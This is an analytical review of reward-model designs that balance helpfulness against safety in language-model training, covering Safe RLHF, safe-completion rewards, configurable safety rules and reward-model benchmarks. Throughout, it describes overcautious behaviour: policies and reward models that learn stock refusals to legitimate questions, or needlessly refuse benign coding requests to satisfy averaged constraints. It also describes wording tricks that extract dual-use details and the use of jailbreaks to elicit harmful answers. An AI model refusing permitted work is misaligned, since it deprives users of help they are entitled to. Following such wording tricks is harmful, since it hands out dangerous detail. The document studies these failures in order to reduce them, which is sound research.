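The method relies on the rating that GPT-4o gives consistently. This is a sensible way to handle noise, but on risky questions it lowers the weight on harmlessness when GPT-4o rates a response's harmfulness inconsistently. Many developers would want to raise the weight in those cases.

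The adjustment also makes the weights depend on the response, because each response has its own ratings. Suppose the wifi request starts with a weight of 0.7 on harmlessness, and GPT-4o's harmlessness ratings of the compliant reply vary a lot. Moving that reply's weights 70% of the way towards equal would lower its harmlessness weight to 0.56 and raise its combined score from −0.8 to −0.24. If the bare refusal keeps its original weights, its score stays at −0.3, and it now ranks below the compliant reply. An adjustment that large may be rare, but this kind of reversal can't happen when the weights depend only on the prompt.

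### Did the changing weights help?

The Pragma-VL reward model has three outputs, or heads: helpfulness, harmlessness and the combined score. It has no gate and never outputs the weights. It learns to predict the combined score directly from the question and response, using the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\lambda)\,\log\sigma\big(r_w(x,y_c)-r_w(x,y_r)\big)+\lambda\,\lVert \mathbf{r}(x,y)-\mathbf{s}\rVert^2$$

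The first term ranks pairs by the combined score r_w. The second pulls all three outputs, written together as **r**, towards their labels **s**. A developer who wants to know what weight the model is using has to work backwards, from

$$w_s = \frac{r_w - H}{S - H}$$

and even this is only a rough guide, because nothing forces the three outputs to fit together exactly.

Wen and colleagues compared this parallel design with two others built on the same 7-billion-parameter network. The accuracy column covers pairs with clearly different combined scores. The last two columns show how often a chat model trained on each reward beat the original model on the BeaverTails-V test.

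| Design | What produces the combined score | Accuracy | More helpful | More harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | One head that reads the question and response | 79.1% | 13.9% | 29.1% |
| Sequential | A small network that sees only the two separate scores | 85.5% | 51.4% | 52.6% |
| Parallel | A head trained together with the two separate scores | 96.3% | 62.7% | 67.9% |

The sequential design can't vary its weights by prompt, so responses to two different questions get the same combined score if their helpfulness and harmlessness scores match. Its 10.8-point deficit is therefore the closest thing in the paper to evidence for prompt-conditioned weights, but the evidence is weak because the sequential model's separate scores were also less accurate. It ranked 87.9% of pairs correctly on harmlessness, compared with 92.6% for the parallel model.

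The single-head model also takes the question as input, yet it performed worst. The chat model trained with it learned to give stock refusals to both legitimate and harmful questions, so access to the question is clearly not enough. Because the labels used weights that varied by question, a model with access to the question has an advantage at predicting them, whether or not those weights are right.

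The chat model's overall results are strong, though part of the gain comes from preparatory training that teaches it to notice risks in images:

| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | More helpful | More harmless | Attacks that succeed | Safe replies to risky combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50.0% | 50.0% | 48.8% | 38.8% |
| Preparation only | 58.7% | 65.5% | 41.1% | 48.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.5% | 65.1% | 38.8% | 59.9% |
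| Both | 62.7% | 67.9% | 31.7% | 63.5% |

The last column shows results on SIUO, a test in which a harmless image and a harmless question become risky together. Most of the improvement there comes from reinforcement learning with the new reward. The full method also beat a version of Safe RLHF that used the same team's reward models, but that baseline uses a different training algorithm as well as different weighting.

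None of these experiments isolates the effect of the changing weights. That would require a parallel model trained on the same ratings with one constant pair of weights, which Wen and colleagues did not report. They also used GPT-4o both to label the training data and to judge every result in the table above. If GPT-4o favors refusals with long explanations, the chat model learned to write them from GPT-4o's labels and then scored higher for doing so. The tests of general skill do not have this problem, and they show little change. The model's score on a mathematics test went from 67.8% to 67.2%.

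### Putting the safety policy into the input

The right ranking can depend on who runs the chatbot as well as on the prompt. Most publishers would accept a story in which the characters share a bottle of wine, but a publisher whose house rules forbid any mention of drinking would not. A gate whose only input is the prompt must use the same weights for every publisher that sends the same prompt.

*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) presents the Configurable Safety Reward Model, developed at Johns Hopkins and Meta. The model takes as input a conversation, the latest response and a list of safety rules in plain language. It outputs a label, safe or unsafe, and a score between 0 and 1. The safety score, S(x, y, p), depends directly on the text of the rules, p, so the weights don't need to change.

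A model trained on one set of rules tends to memorise them and ignore the text. To prevent this, the researchers keep real conversations and vary the rules in two ways.

- **Adding and removing categories.** For each conversation, a language model invents one rule that the response would break and one that it would not. The program drops some existing rules at random and may insert the new ones. The correct label follows by logic: the response is unsafe if the final list contains a rule that it breaks.
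- **Changing the strictness.** A language model divides a category such as violence into subcategories, orders them by severity, and writes descriptions that forbid more or fewer of them. The same response should then look less safe under the stricter description.

Language models often write descriptions that don't have the intended strictness, so the researchers test each pair of lenient and strict descriptions. They keep a pair only if they can be 95% confident that more than 95% of responses that break the lenient version also break the strict one. This takes at least 59 responses that break the lenient version if all of them also break the strict one, and at least 93 if one doesn't.

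The pairs then enter a loss much like the usual one, except that the response stays the same and the rules change:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(s(x,y,p_{\text{lenient}})-s(x,y,p_{\text{strict}})-m\big)$$

Here s is the log of the odds that the model calls the response safe. The paper prints the strict and lenient terms the other way round, presumably by mistake, since that would teach the model that stricter rules make a response safer. The margin m is similar to Llama 2's, but raising it from 0 to 1 in a smaller model cut the F1 score on one test from 89.0 to 75.7. The filter establishes which description is stricter but not by how much, so there is no reason to require a fixed gap in s.

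### How well it follows new rules

Jiang and colleagues tested the model on rules that it had not seen in training. CoSApien has 200 prompts with rules for settings such as a games company and a public prosecutor's office. DynaBench has longer rules, written to be logically difficult. The numbers are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

| Model | CoSApien | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, before training | 81.4 | 73.4 |
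| Trained without either kind of variation | 82.4 | 66.8 |
| Trained with changes of strictness only | 81.5 | 69.2 |
| Trained with both | 94.6 | 75.8 |

Adding and removing categories during training accounts for nearly all the improvement on CoSApien. On DynaBench, the finished model is only slightly better than the one it started from, and training without these category changes made it worse. Ordinary safety training apparently taught the model what is usually unsafe but made it less responsive to the rules in the prompt.

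The finished model keeps some of that tendency. It labeled 84.3% of responses that broke one particular rule as unsafe. Deleting the rule lowered this by only 12.5 points, while replacing it with explicit permission lowered it by 70.8. Explicit permission therefore works better than omitting the prohibition when a developer wants to allow something. Contradictory rules are riskier. When the rules both forbade and allowed a privacy violation, the model flagged just 8.8% of the violations, compared with 95.6% under the prohibition alone.

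To test the model as a training signal, the researchers used it to train a small Mistral model to follow five sets of rules from CoSApien. The reward was the product of the safety score and a separate helpfulness score. These are averages over the five sets, using the online training method:

| Source of the safety score | Safety | Helpfulness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard 3, a standard safety classifier | 0.73 | 4.44 | 3.25 |
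| Llama 3.1 with the rules in its input | 0.90 | 3.61 | 3.28 |
| Configurable Safety Reward Model | 0.81 | 4.80 | 3.87 |

For every set of rules, the policies trained with the new reward model had the best combined score but were less safe than those trained with plain Llama 3.1. They scored higher because they were much more helpful, and a prosecutor's office might not accept that trade-off.

The logarithm of the product is log S + log H, so the two terms have equal weights that do not change with the prompt. The product still gave different rankings under different rules because the safety score took the rules as input. This suggests that a safety score conditioned on its context can achieve much of the effect of a gate, though Jiang and colleagues did not compare the two.

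### Choosing rules for each pair

A gate can also be all-or-nothing, with a weight of 1 for a few rules and 0 for the rest. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RuleAdapter*, the published version of *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, choose five rules out of 100 for each pair of responses. They pick the rules on which the two responses differ most, with a bonus for rules whose wording is close to the prompt:

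$$\max_{s}\;\sum_{i} s_i\Big(\big|\psi_i(x,y_A)-\psi_i(x,y_B)\big|+\gamma\,\text{sim}(x,u_i)\Big)$$

Here ψᵢ is a language model's rating under rule uᵢ, and sᵢ is 1 for the five chosen rules and 0 for the others. A 3-billion-parameter model learns to predict which five rules are chosen, which avoids rating every response on all 100. The response with the higher average rating on the five rules wins, and an ordinary reward model then trains on the resulting labels.

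The selection of rules depends on both responses as well as the prompt, so it could not serve as a gate for scoring one response at a time. Li and colleagues use it only to make labels, and the finished reward model has no explicit weights. They prove that choosing the rules on which the two responses differ most gives the most information about the true preference. However, they assume that a rule is more likely to be right when it separates the responses more, which is most of what needs to be shown.

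They compared several ways of choosing rules, using 1,000 training pairs and the 740 safety pairs in RewardBench:

| Rules used for labelling | All safety pairs | "Do Not Answer" pairs | XSTest pairs where answering is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 92.7% | 77.2% | 96.4% |
| The same five for every pair | 92.9% | 77.2% | 96.0% |
| All 100 | 93.9% | 81.6% | 95.6% |
| Five chosen for each pair | 95.1% | 91.2% | 93.2% |

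Choosing rules for each pair gave the best total. Compared with using all 100 rules, it got about nine more pairs right out of 740. It gained 13 on "Do Not Answer", where refusing is always right, and lost six on borderline prompts. This looks more like a stronger leaning towards refusal than better judgement about when to refuse.

The same pattern appeared when the researchers relabelled 5,000 of Anthropic's pairs. Total accuracy was higher with the new labels than with the human ones (93.7% versus 91.2%), but accuracy on borderline prompts was lower (89.6% versus 94.0%). Most of the 100 rules concern harm or good conduct and few concern usefulness, so the five rules with the largest differences will usually favour the more cautious response.

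### One weight per rule

*ENCORE* takes the opposite approach and gives each rule one weight for all prompts. It needs no preference data to set them. A language model rates responses under ten safety rules, and the weight of each rule depends on the entropy of its ratings, a measure of how evenly they spread over the possible values:

$$w_k=\frac{e^{-\mathcal{H}_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-\mathcal{H}_j/\tau}}, \qquad \mathcal{H}_k=-\sum_v p_k(v)\log p_k(v)$$

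Here p_k(v) is the share of ratings under rule k that have the value v, and τ is normally 2. A rule with ratings split evenly between two values has an entropy of 0.69, and one with ratings spread evenly over ten values has an entropy of 2.30. If those were the only two rules, their weights would be 0.69 and 0.31.

The justification is mainly empirical. Across the ten rules, the correlation between a rule's entropy and its accuracy at picking the response people preferred was between −0.84 and −0.96, depending on the dataset. With 20 rules and a smaller rating model, it was −0.89. This relationship need not hold everywhere. For example, a rule that always rated the better response 1 and the worse one 0 would be perfectly accurate, but it would also have the highest entropy possible for a rule with two ratings.

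*ENCORE* also includes the comparison that the ArmoRM paper lacks. The researchers trained one set of ten safety scores, then combined them in different ways:

| Weights | All safety pairs | "Do Not Answer" pairs | XSTest pairs where answering is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.2% | 81.6% | 65.3% |
| Equal | 85.5% | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| Gate like ArmoRM's | 86.0% | 77.2% | 73.6% |
| Entropy | 88.5% | 91.9% | 72.4% |

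The gate performed only slightly better than equal weights and worse than fixed entropy weights. On this evidence, a developer combining several safety scores doesn't need weights that vary by prompt.

The result provides little evidence about how to balance safety against helpfulness, because all ten scores measure safety. The gate can emphasise privacy on one prompt and discrimination on another, but it has no helpfulness score to favour on a question about a Python process. It still did best on the borderline pairs, which a gate is supposed to help with, but it led the entropy weights there by only three pairs out of 250.

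### Do learned weights work on new prompts?

*ENCORE* also argues against a gate because learned weights often generalise poorly and developers have to recalibrate them for each new dataset. It offers no citation or experiment to support this. Its own results are mild evidence against the claim, since the gate did at least as well as equal weights on RewardBench, which was not part of the training data. ArmoRM's good score on the same benchmark would also be surprising if its gate failed whenever the data changed, although other parts of the model could explain that score.

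The worry is still reasonable. In *Evolutionary Soups*, Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) use a gate inside the policy to mix several specialist models at each layer. They prove that their search for good gates tends to eliminate weak ones, but the proof covers only prompts drawn from the same source as the training data. They make no claim about unfamiliar prompts or deliberate attacks.

The best evidence of a real failure comes from DynaBench, where safety training without varied rules left the model worse at applying new ones. That model takes rules as input rather than setting weights, but a gate could fail in the same way, for example if its training data had few innocent uses of alarming words. A direct test would leave one category of prompt out of the gate's training and then measure the ranking on that category. Neither the ArmoRM paper nor *ENCORE* reports such a test.

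## Weighting by the response instead of the prompt

The switches, rules and gates described so far all get their weights from the request. This works only if the request reveals what the user intends, which it often doesn't. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI give the example of someone who asks how much energy it takes to light a firework. The person could be preparing a display, doing a school project or building something dangerous, and the question looks the same in each case.

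### One answer, two wordings

OpenAI trained its model o3 either to comply or to refuse. Yuan and colleagues gave o3 two versions of a fireworks question that asked for the same technical figures. It fully answered the version that read like an engineering exercise and refused the slightly more suggestive one. Someone who wanted the figures for a bad purpose could therefore get them by using the engineering wording.

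Prompt-conditioned weights can build this weakness into the reward. Suppose the detailed answer scores 0.95 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, and a switch labels the first wording harmless and the second harmful. The answer then earns a reward of 0.95 under the first wording and 0.1 under the second, so the policy learns to give the details to anyone who phrases the request innocently.

This objection is strongest against a switch that ignores safety on prompts labelled harmless. OpenAI's earlier rules ranked disallowed content lowest for every response type, and Chen and colleagues' minimum rule would score the detailed answer 0.1 for either wording.

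Models are still sensitive to wording. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built 115 tasks, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version, and tested 20 models on five wordings of every dual-use request. On average, the models responded safely to all five wordings for 53% of the tasks, to none of them for 21%, and to only some of them for the other 25%.

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

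OpenAI's alternative, introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, is safe-completion training. On safety-related prompts, a reward model gives each response two scores between 0 and 1:

- **Safety, s**, is 1 if the response fully complies with OpenAI's content policy and 0 if it is a severe or definite violation. Minor and borderline violations fall in between.
- **Helpfulness, h**, is high if the response does what the user asked, or if it helps indirectly, for example by explaining a refusal and suggesting a good alternative.

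The reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

Written as a weighted sum, the weight on helpfulness is the response's own safety score, and there is no separate safety term. The weight in Llama 2 also depended on the response, but it jumped at a threshold of 0.15 instead of changing smoothly as it does here.

The product avoids the flaw of a gate that reads the response, because the policy can increase the weight on helpfulness only by increasing the safety score. The developer wants this, provided the safety score is hard to raise without making the response safer.

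The product doesn't correct a bad safety score. These are the scores from the earlier example of a fixed weight, with one better refusal added:

| Response | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wifi: compliance | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| Wifi: bare refusal | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| Wifi: refusal that suggests asking for a guest password | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 |
| Python: answer | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Python: refusal | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

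The Python answer wins easily, but compliance with the wifi request beats refusal unless the refusal includes a useful suggestion. Credit for indirect help therefore gives the policy a safe response that can score higher than an unsafe one.

### What the product guarantees

Better safety scores would fix the wifi example, since compliance with s = 0 earns nothing. But OpenAI grades violations by severity, and a mild violation can still outrank a safe response. A borderline violation with h = 0.9 and s = 0.5 earns 0.45, while a safe but poor refusal with h = 0.3 and s = 1 earns only 0.30. In general, a violation beats a fully safe response whenever

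$$h_{\text{violation}} \cdot s_{\text{violation}} > h_{\text{safe}}$$

Only a response with s = 0 is sure to rank at the bottom, and even it ties with a safe response that has h = 0. A developer may accept this ordering for trivial violations, but it is more worrying for a dual-use prompt. A usable guide to car theft with h = 0.9 and s = 0.2 scores 0.18, more than a flat refusal with h = 0.1, although a broad overview with h = 0.6 and s = 1 would score higher than both.

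Raising safety to a power, r = h·sᵏ, can make the ranking stricter. With k = 2, the borderline violation scores 0.225 and drops below the poor refusal. The exponent k acts as a fixed safety weight, which the developer has to choose.

### How safe-completion models performed

Yuan and colleagues made two comparisons. In the controlled one, they trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one to refuse and the other to give safe completions. Both versions had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and otherwise the same data. The second compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in architecture, data and general ability.

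They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four responses from each model to every prompt. A reasoning model sorted the prompts by intent and graded the responses:

| Intent of the prompt | Controlled pair: effect of safe completions | GPT-5 compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar safety, slightly more helpful | Safer and more helpful |
| Dual-use | Safer, slightly more helpful | Safer by 9 percentage points, more helpful |
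| Malicious | Similar safety, much more helpful | Safer by 10 points, more helpful |

The controlled pair supports the claim that the new training makes models safer on dual-use prompts, where the benefit should be largest if the objection about hidden intent is right. It doesn't support the same claim for malicious prompts, and on those about illegal activity, the controlled safe-completion model was slightly less safe than its counterpart. GPT-5's 10-point gain over o3 on malicious prompts is probably due in large part to other differences between the two models, though Yuan and colleagues suggest that stronger models are also better at learning safe completion.

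Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4. The scale gives 1 to a bare refusal, 2 to safety advice and 3 to a useful alternative, so much of the gain comes from refusing more constructively.

OpenAI also had people compare responses to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. Three to five reviewers judged each pair without seeing the company's content policy:

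| | Controlled: refusal | Controlled: safe completion | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of responses rated safe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Share of comparisons won on helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Average safety rating, 0 to 3 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.59 |

The rest of the helpfulness comparisons were ties. The controlled pair showed a large gain in helpfulness and a small gain in safety. Reviewers also gave the lowest safety rating to the safe-completion model a third less often than to its counterpart, and to GPT-5 half as often as to o3.

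In both comparisons, the remaining unsafe responses also shifted from moderate and high harm towards low and negligible harm. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A plausible reason is that the graded safety score penalises mild violations less than severe ones.

This evidence is for the whole training method, so the product's own contribution is unknown. The safe-completion model also learned from different examples before reinforcement learning, and Yuan and colleagues report no version that kept those examples but replaced the product with a weighted sum or a minimum.

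Outside tests are less favorable. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), which tests models that read images, found that the GPT-5 family had the highest rate of safe completion, averaging only 7.9%.

Uppaal and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the idea that a general answer is a safe one. Their grader judged these shares of responses to dual-use prompts unsafe, averaged over the models:

| Kind of response | Unsafe |
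|---|---|
| Direct answer to the request | 52% |
| High-level answer on the same topic | 58% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the task | 19% |

For the question about car thieves, the last kind of response might explain how to protect a car. The percentages are rough, since the grader's harm ratings on dual-use prompts differed from people's by an average of 0.78 on a 0-to-3 scale. Still, a safety score that rewards vagueness would miss many of these failures.

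The same study supports scoring the response. Uppaal and colleagues took the dual-use prompts to which a model had responded unsafely, showed the model only the prompt, and asked what kind of response was appropriate. GPT-5.4 more often chose a restricted answer or a refusal than a full answer. In those cases, labeling the prompt correctly would not have been enough, because the model failed when it wrote the response.

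### The prompt still matters

Safe-completion training bases the safety judgement more on the response, but the judgement still depends on the prompt. Every prompt has a safety category, such as illegal activity or privacy, and each category has its own specification of what counts as unsafe. The safety score is therefore a function s(x, y) of the prompt x and the response y, where x determines which specification applies. If a classifier assigns the wrong category, the reward model may apply the wrong rules to a good response.

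The same response can also be safe or unsafe depending on the intent stated in the prompt. OpenAI's policy allows a broad overview of car theft, but a person who says they want to steal a particular car should get a refusal, even if the overview contains nothing the policy would otherwise forbid.

This makes the outcome depend partly on wording again, but the consequences are smaller. Someone who hides a bad intention gets the overview, while the detailed guide still scores low for safety. Under a switch that ignored the safety score, hiding the intention would have been enough to get the guide.

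### Safe RLHF and its multiplier

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024), an older method first released in 2023, also adjusts the balance between helpfulness and safety during training, but based on the average safety of all responses. It trains the policy to be as helpful as possible while keeping that average within a limit.

"Safe RLHF" trains a helpfulness model and a separate cost model, whose score C is positive for unsafe responses and negative for safe ones. The cost model's loss is the one described earlier for PKU-SafeRLHF, with the sign reversed. The safety labels in that loss greatly improve classification accuracy. A model trained on comparisons alone correctly classified only 55.4% of responses as safe or unsafe, compared with 95.6% for the first cost model.

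Ideally, every response would have a cost of zero or less. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains why this is hard to achieve with neural networks: the limit would have to hold for every possible response. Safe RLHF settles for the average:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}[H(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

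Here θ is the policy's parameters, and d sets how strict the limit is. Dai and colleagues used d = 0 in the first of three rounds and d = 3 in the other two. Setting d = 3 requires an average cost of −3 or less.

To enforce the limit, they use a Lagrange multiplier λ, a penalty rate that changes during training:

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\big[-\mathbb{E}[H(x,y)]+\lambda J_C(\theta)\big], \qquad \ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C(\theta_k)$$

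The reward for each response is effectively H − λC. The multiplier λ rises when the average cost of recent responses is above the limit and falls when it is below. At the first round's learning rate of α = 0.01, an average cost 2 above the limit raises λ from 1 to about 1.02. The training loss also divides everything by 1 + λ, so when λ is 4, safety has a weight of 0.8 and helpfulness has a weight of 0.2.

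Safe RLHF adjusts the weight over time, so the developer no longer has to guess it, but at any moment the weight is the same for every prompt. Prompt-conditioned weighting lets it vary between prompts.

Dai and colleagues compared the multiplier λ with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 5 or more, and of 0.5 or less, improved one aim at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but fell short of Safe RLHF. This advantage is slightly puzzling, because once λ stops changing, the reward is an ordinary fixed-weight sum. Either the best fixed weight lay between the ones they tried, or changing the weight during training itself helps.

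Over the three rounds, the share of harmful responses fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The multiplier explains only part of the drop, because each round also used new preference data, and from the second round researchers added prompts that had drawn harmful responses from the previous model. The test prompts focused on safety, so over-refusal was largely unmeasured.

### How an average hides an unsafe category

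A shared multiplier can satisfy the limit in the wrong way. Suppose the Python question and the wifi request are equally common, the average cost has to be −2 or less, and the scores are as follows:

| Response | Helpfulness H | Cost C |
|---|---|---|
| Python: answer | 0.9 | −2 |
| Python: refusal | 0.1 | −10 |
| Wifi: compliance | 0.9 | 1 |
| Wifi: refusal | 0.1 | −3 |

Refusing either request loses 0.8 in helpfulness, but it lowers the cost by 8 for the Python question and by only 4 for the wifi request. Needlessly refusing the Python question therefore lowers the average cost more for the same loss in helpfulness. Refusing scores higher than answering when λ is above 0.1 for the Python question, but only when λ is above 0.2 for the wifi request.

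When λ is below 0.1, the policy answers both prompts, the average cost is −0.5, and λ rises. When λ is just above 0.1, the policy refuses the Python question, the average cost drops to −4.5, and λ falls. Ignoring the KL penalty, λ settles near 0.1. The policy then refuses the Python question three times in eight, which brings the average cost to −2, and complies with every wifi request. Answering the Python question and refusing the wifi request would also have met the limit, with an average cost of −2.5, but the average helpfulness would have been lower (0.5 instead of 0.75).

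Correcting the cost model would solve only half of the problem. If the Python answer had a cost of −10, like the refusal, the policy would have no reason to refuse the Python request. But answering both requests would then give an average cost of −4.5, well within the limit, so λ would fall towards zero and the policy would keep helping people get into their neighbours' wifi.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this safety compensation. One experiment started with a model that already met the safety limit on average, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Further training on the average made it no safer.

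### Limits that averages cannot satisfy

Peng and colleagues' remedy is to count only positive costs. Each response earns

$$H(x,y)-\lambda\max\big(C(x,y),\,0\big)$$

so a very safe response to one prompt can't pay for an unsafe response to another. In the example, both Python responses now have a penalty of zero and the answer wins. The policy refuses the wifi request once λ exceeds 0.8. It will get there, because this λ never falls and keeps rising, up to a cap, as long as any responses are unsafe.

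They compared the method with Safe RLHF on two small models:

| Starting model | Method | Safe, by the cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 7 billion parameters | Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| | Positive costs only | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| | Positive costs only | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

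The new method did better on every measure. The gap between the two safety columns may be partly because GPT-4 judged mostly different prompts, but the cost model also guided the training, so its scores probably overstate safety. All prompts still share one multiplier, λ. If an alarming word gave the Python answer a cost of 0.5, the policy would start refusing to give that answer once λ passed 1.6.

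In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) sort all of the policy's costs from lowest to highest and compare them with those of the model before this training, with the developer choosing which part of the range counts most. A version that counted only the highest costs produced 97% safe responses, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF, but scored lower on helpfulness. A version that counted the whole range equally produced 92%, so the benefit came from concentrating on the worst responses. This helps when the average hides a dangerous category, but it doesn't directly help a category where the model refuses too often.

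*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a safety test on held-out data, which a model has to pass before release. The test guards against an average that looked safe by luck, but safe responses can still offset unsafe ones because the limit applies to expected cost.

The most direct solution gives each kind of error its own limit. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) does this for models that read images, with one set of harmful prompts and one of benign prompts:

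$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in\text{harmful}}[p_h]\le\varepsilon_h, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{x\in\text{benign}}[p_r]\le\varepsilon_r$$

Here p_h is the probability that a response gives real help with a harmful request, and p_r is the probability that it refuses or deflects. Each limit has its own multiplier. If the policy complies with too many wifi requests, the penalty for harmful help rises, and refusing Python questions can't lower it. If the policy refuses too many Python questions, the penalty for refusals rises.

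The scorer in this method judges only the response, because models asked whether a prompt is harmful tend to flag benign prompts. The dataset supplies the harmful or benign label, which determines the multiplier. Replacing the shared multiplier therefore makes the weight depend on the prompt again and requires correct labels. Using two limits also still averages across topics, so very safe responses to requests about violence can offset unsafe responses to requests about privacy.

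## Testing the ranking on each type of prompt

An average can hide a reward model's errors as easily as it hides a policy's. The usual measure is pairwise accuracy, or how often the reward model scores the preferred response higher. Suppose a developer tests two reward models on equal numbers of prompts that a model should refuse and prompts that it should answer:

| Reward model | Should refuse | Should respond | Average |
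|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 50% | 74% |
| B | 74% | 74% | 74% |

Model A prefers the refusal on half the legitimate prompts, so it would probably train a policy that rarely does harm but often declines reasonable requests. Model B would train one that declines some reasonable requests and helps with about a quarter of the harmful ones.

Reporting the two columns separately solves this for harmful and borderline prompts. On ordinary prompts, a useful answer should also score higher than a refusal. A dual-use prompt needs three comparisons because it has three responses to rank. For the question about car thieves, the overview should rank first, the refusal second and the detailed guide last. A reward model that always prefers the more cautious response gets two of the three comparisons right, and one that always prefers more detail gets one.

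### How the main tests are built

Three public tests of reward models have a safety part:

| Test | Safety items | Preferred response | Rejected response | Prompts it omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, March 2024 | 490 should refuse, 250 should respond | Refusal, or answer | Harmful answer, or refusal | Dual-use |
| RM-Bench, October 2024 | 284 should refuse, 157 should respond | Refusal, or answer | Harmful answer, or refusal | Dual-use |
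| RewardBench 2, June 2025 | 450 should refuse | One refusal | Three harmful answers | Borderline and dual-use |

All three cover ordinary prompts in other sections, but there the rejected response is generally a worse answer and not a refusal.

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) takes its "should respond" prompts from XSTest. Its "should refuse" prompts come from XSTest, the Do Not Answer dataset, and a collection of dangerous and offensive requests from the Allen Institute for AI.

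Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, added a check on style. They wrote each response in a short version, a detailed version, and a detailed version with headings and bullet points, then compared every version of the preferred response with every version of the rejected one, for nine comparisons per prompt. In the three hard ones, the worse response has the more elaborate style, as when a long, well-formatted harmful answer is compared with a one-line refusal. A reward model that simply gives longer responses higher scores will fail these comparisons.

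*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by requiring the refusal to beat all three other answers, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. One prompt asks for a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. Recent models refused such prompts so reliably that the researchers needed less careful models and simple jailbreaks to get enough bad answers.

A reward model that always prefers refusal would score 100% on this safety part. Tanwar and Atanasova's harmlessness-only models come close to doing so, and they scored 69.7% on RewardBench 2's safety items, far above chance. Their RM-Bench scores reveal the problem, at 97.4% on "should refuse" and 11.6% on "should respond".

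### Results by type of prompt

The RewardBench paper gives scores for each safety subset, which makes it possible to recalculate the totals. The "should refuse" column below combines four subsets in proportion to their size:

| Reward model | Should refuse | Should respond | Published average | Recalculated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, 8 billion parameters | 92.2% | 87.2% | 92.2% | 90.5% |
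| Starling, 34 billion | 84.7% | 93.6% | 88.2% | 87.7% |
| Tulu 2, 70 billion | 81.4% | 90.4% | 83.9% | 84.5% |
| StableLM 2, 12 billion | 89.0% | 56.8% | 82.6% | 78.1% |
| Qwen1.5, 14 billion | 86.3% | 41.6% | 76.3% | 71.2% |
| UltraRM, 13 billion | 39.2% | 94.8% | 54.3% | 58.0% |

Tulu 2 and StableLM 2 are 1.3 points apart on the published average, but StableLM 2 gets 43% of the borderline pairs wrong, compared with under 10% for Tulu 2.

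The published averages also seem to contain a mistake. Lambert and colleagues list 154 XSTest prompts that a model should refuse and 250 that it should answer, but the published averages for these models can be reproduced only with those two numbers swapped. The swap lowers the share of "should respond" pairs in the average from 34% to 21% and raises the score of a reward model that always prefers refusal from 66% to 79%. It therefore inflates the scores of overcautious models, which is why StableLM 2 and Qwen1.5 drop the most in the recalculation.

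These models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer results look better but are usually reported as a single score. In June 2025, the best model overall on RewardBench 2, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork series, scored 96.7% on safety. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, acting as judges, scored 88.1% and 89.5%, though their providers' filters may have blocked some prompts. Every item favours refusal, so these scores don't measure how the models handle borderline prompts.

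*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that its new reward model scores 92.6% on the safety section of the original RewardBench, but its main comparison doesn't split that score by prompt type. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) do split their results, but for models of at most 1.7 billion parameters. Anyone who runs RewardBench already has the scores for both types of prompt, so publishing them would take little effort.

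Two newer tests cover differences within safety. Jiang and colleagues used pairs in which annotators preferred a response because it was safer, not because it avoided refusing, along with pairs ordered by how severely the response breaks a rule. Their own model did best by a wide margin, but it had trained on pairs built the same way as most of the test. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models adapt to different preferences, discards any safety item in which a response contains a standard refusal. This removes an easy clue but also prevents the benchmark from detecting over-refusal.

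### Testing the trained policy

A developer also has to test the policy trained with the reward model. XSTest's safe prompts and the 1,319 prompts in the hard part of OR-Bench measure over-refusal. StrongREJECT and HarmBench measure harmful compliance. StrongREJECT has 313 prompts and a grader that scores the responses, and HarmBench has several hundred behaviours that a model should not assist with.

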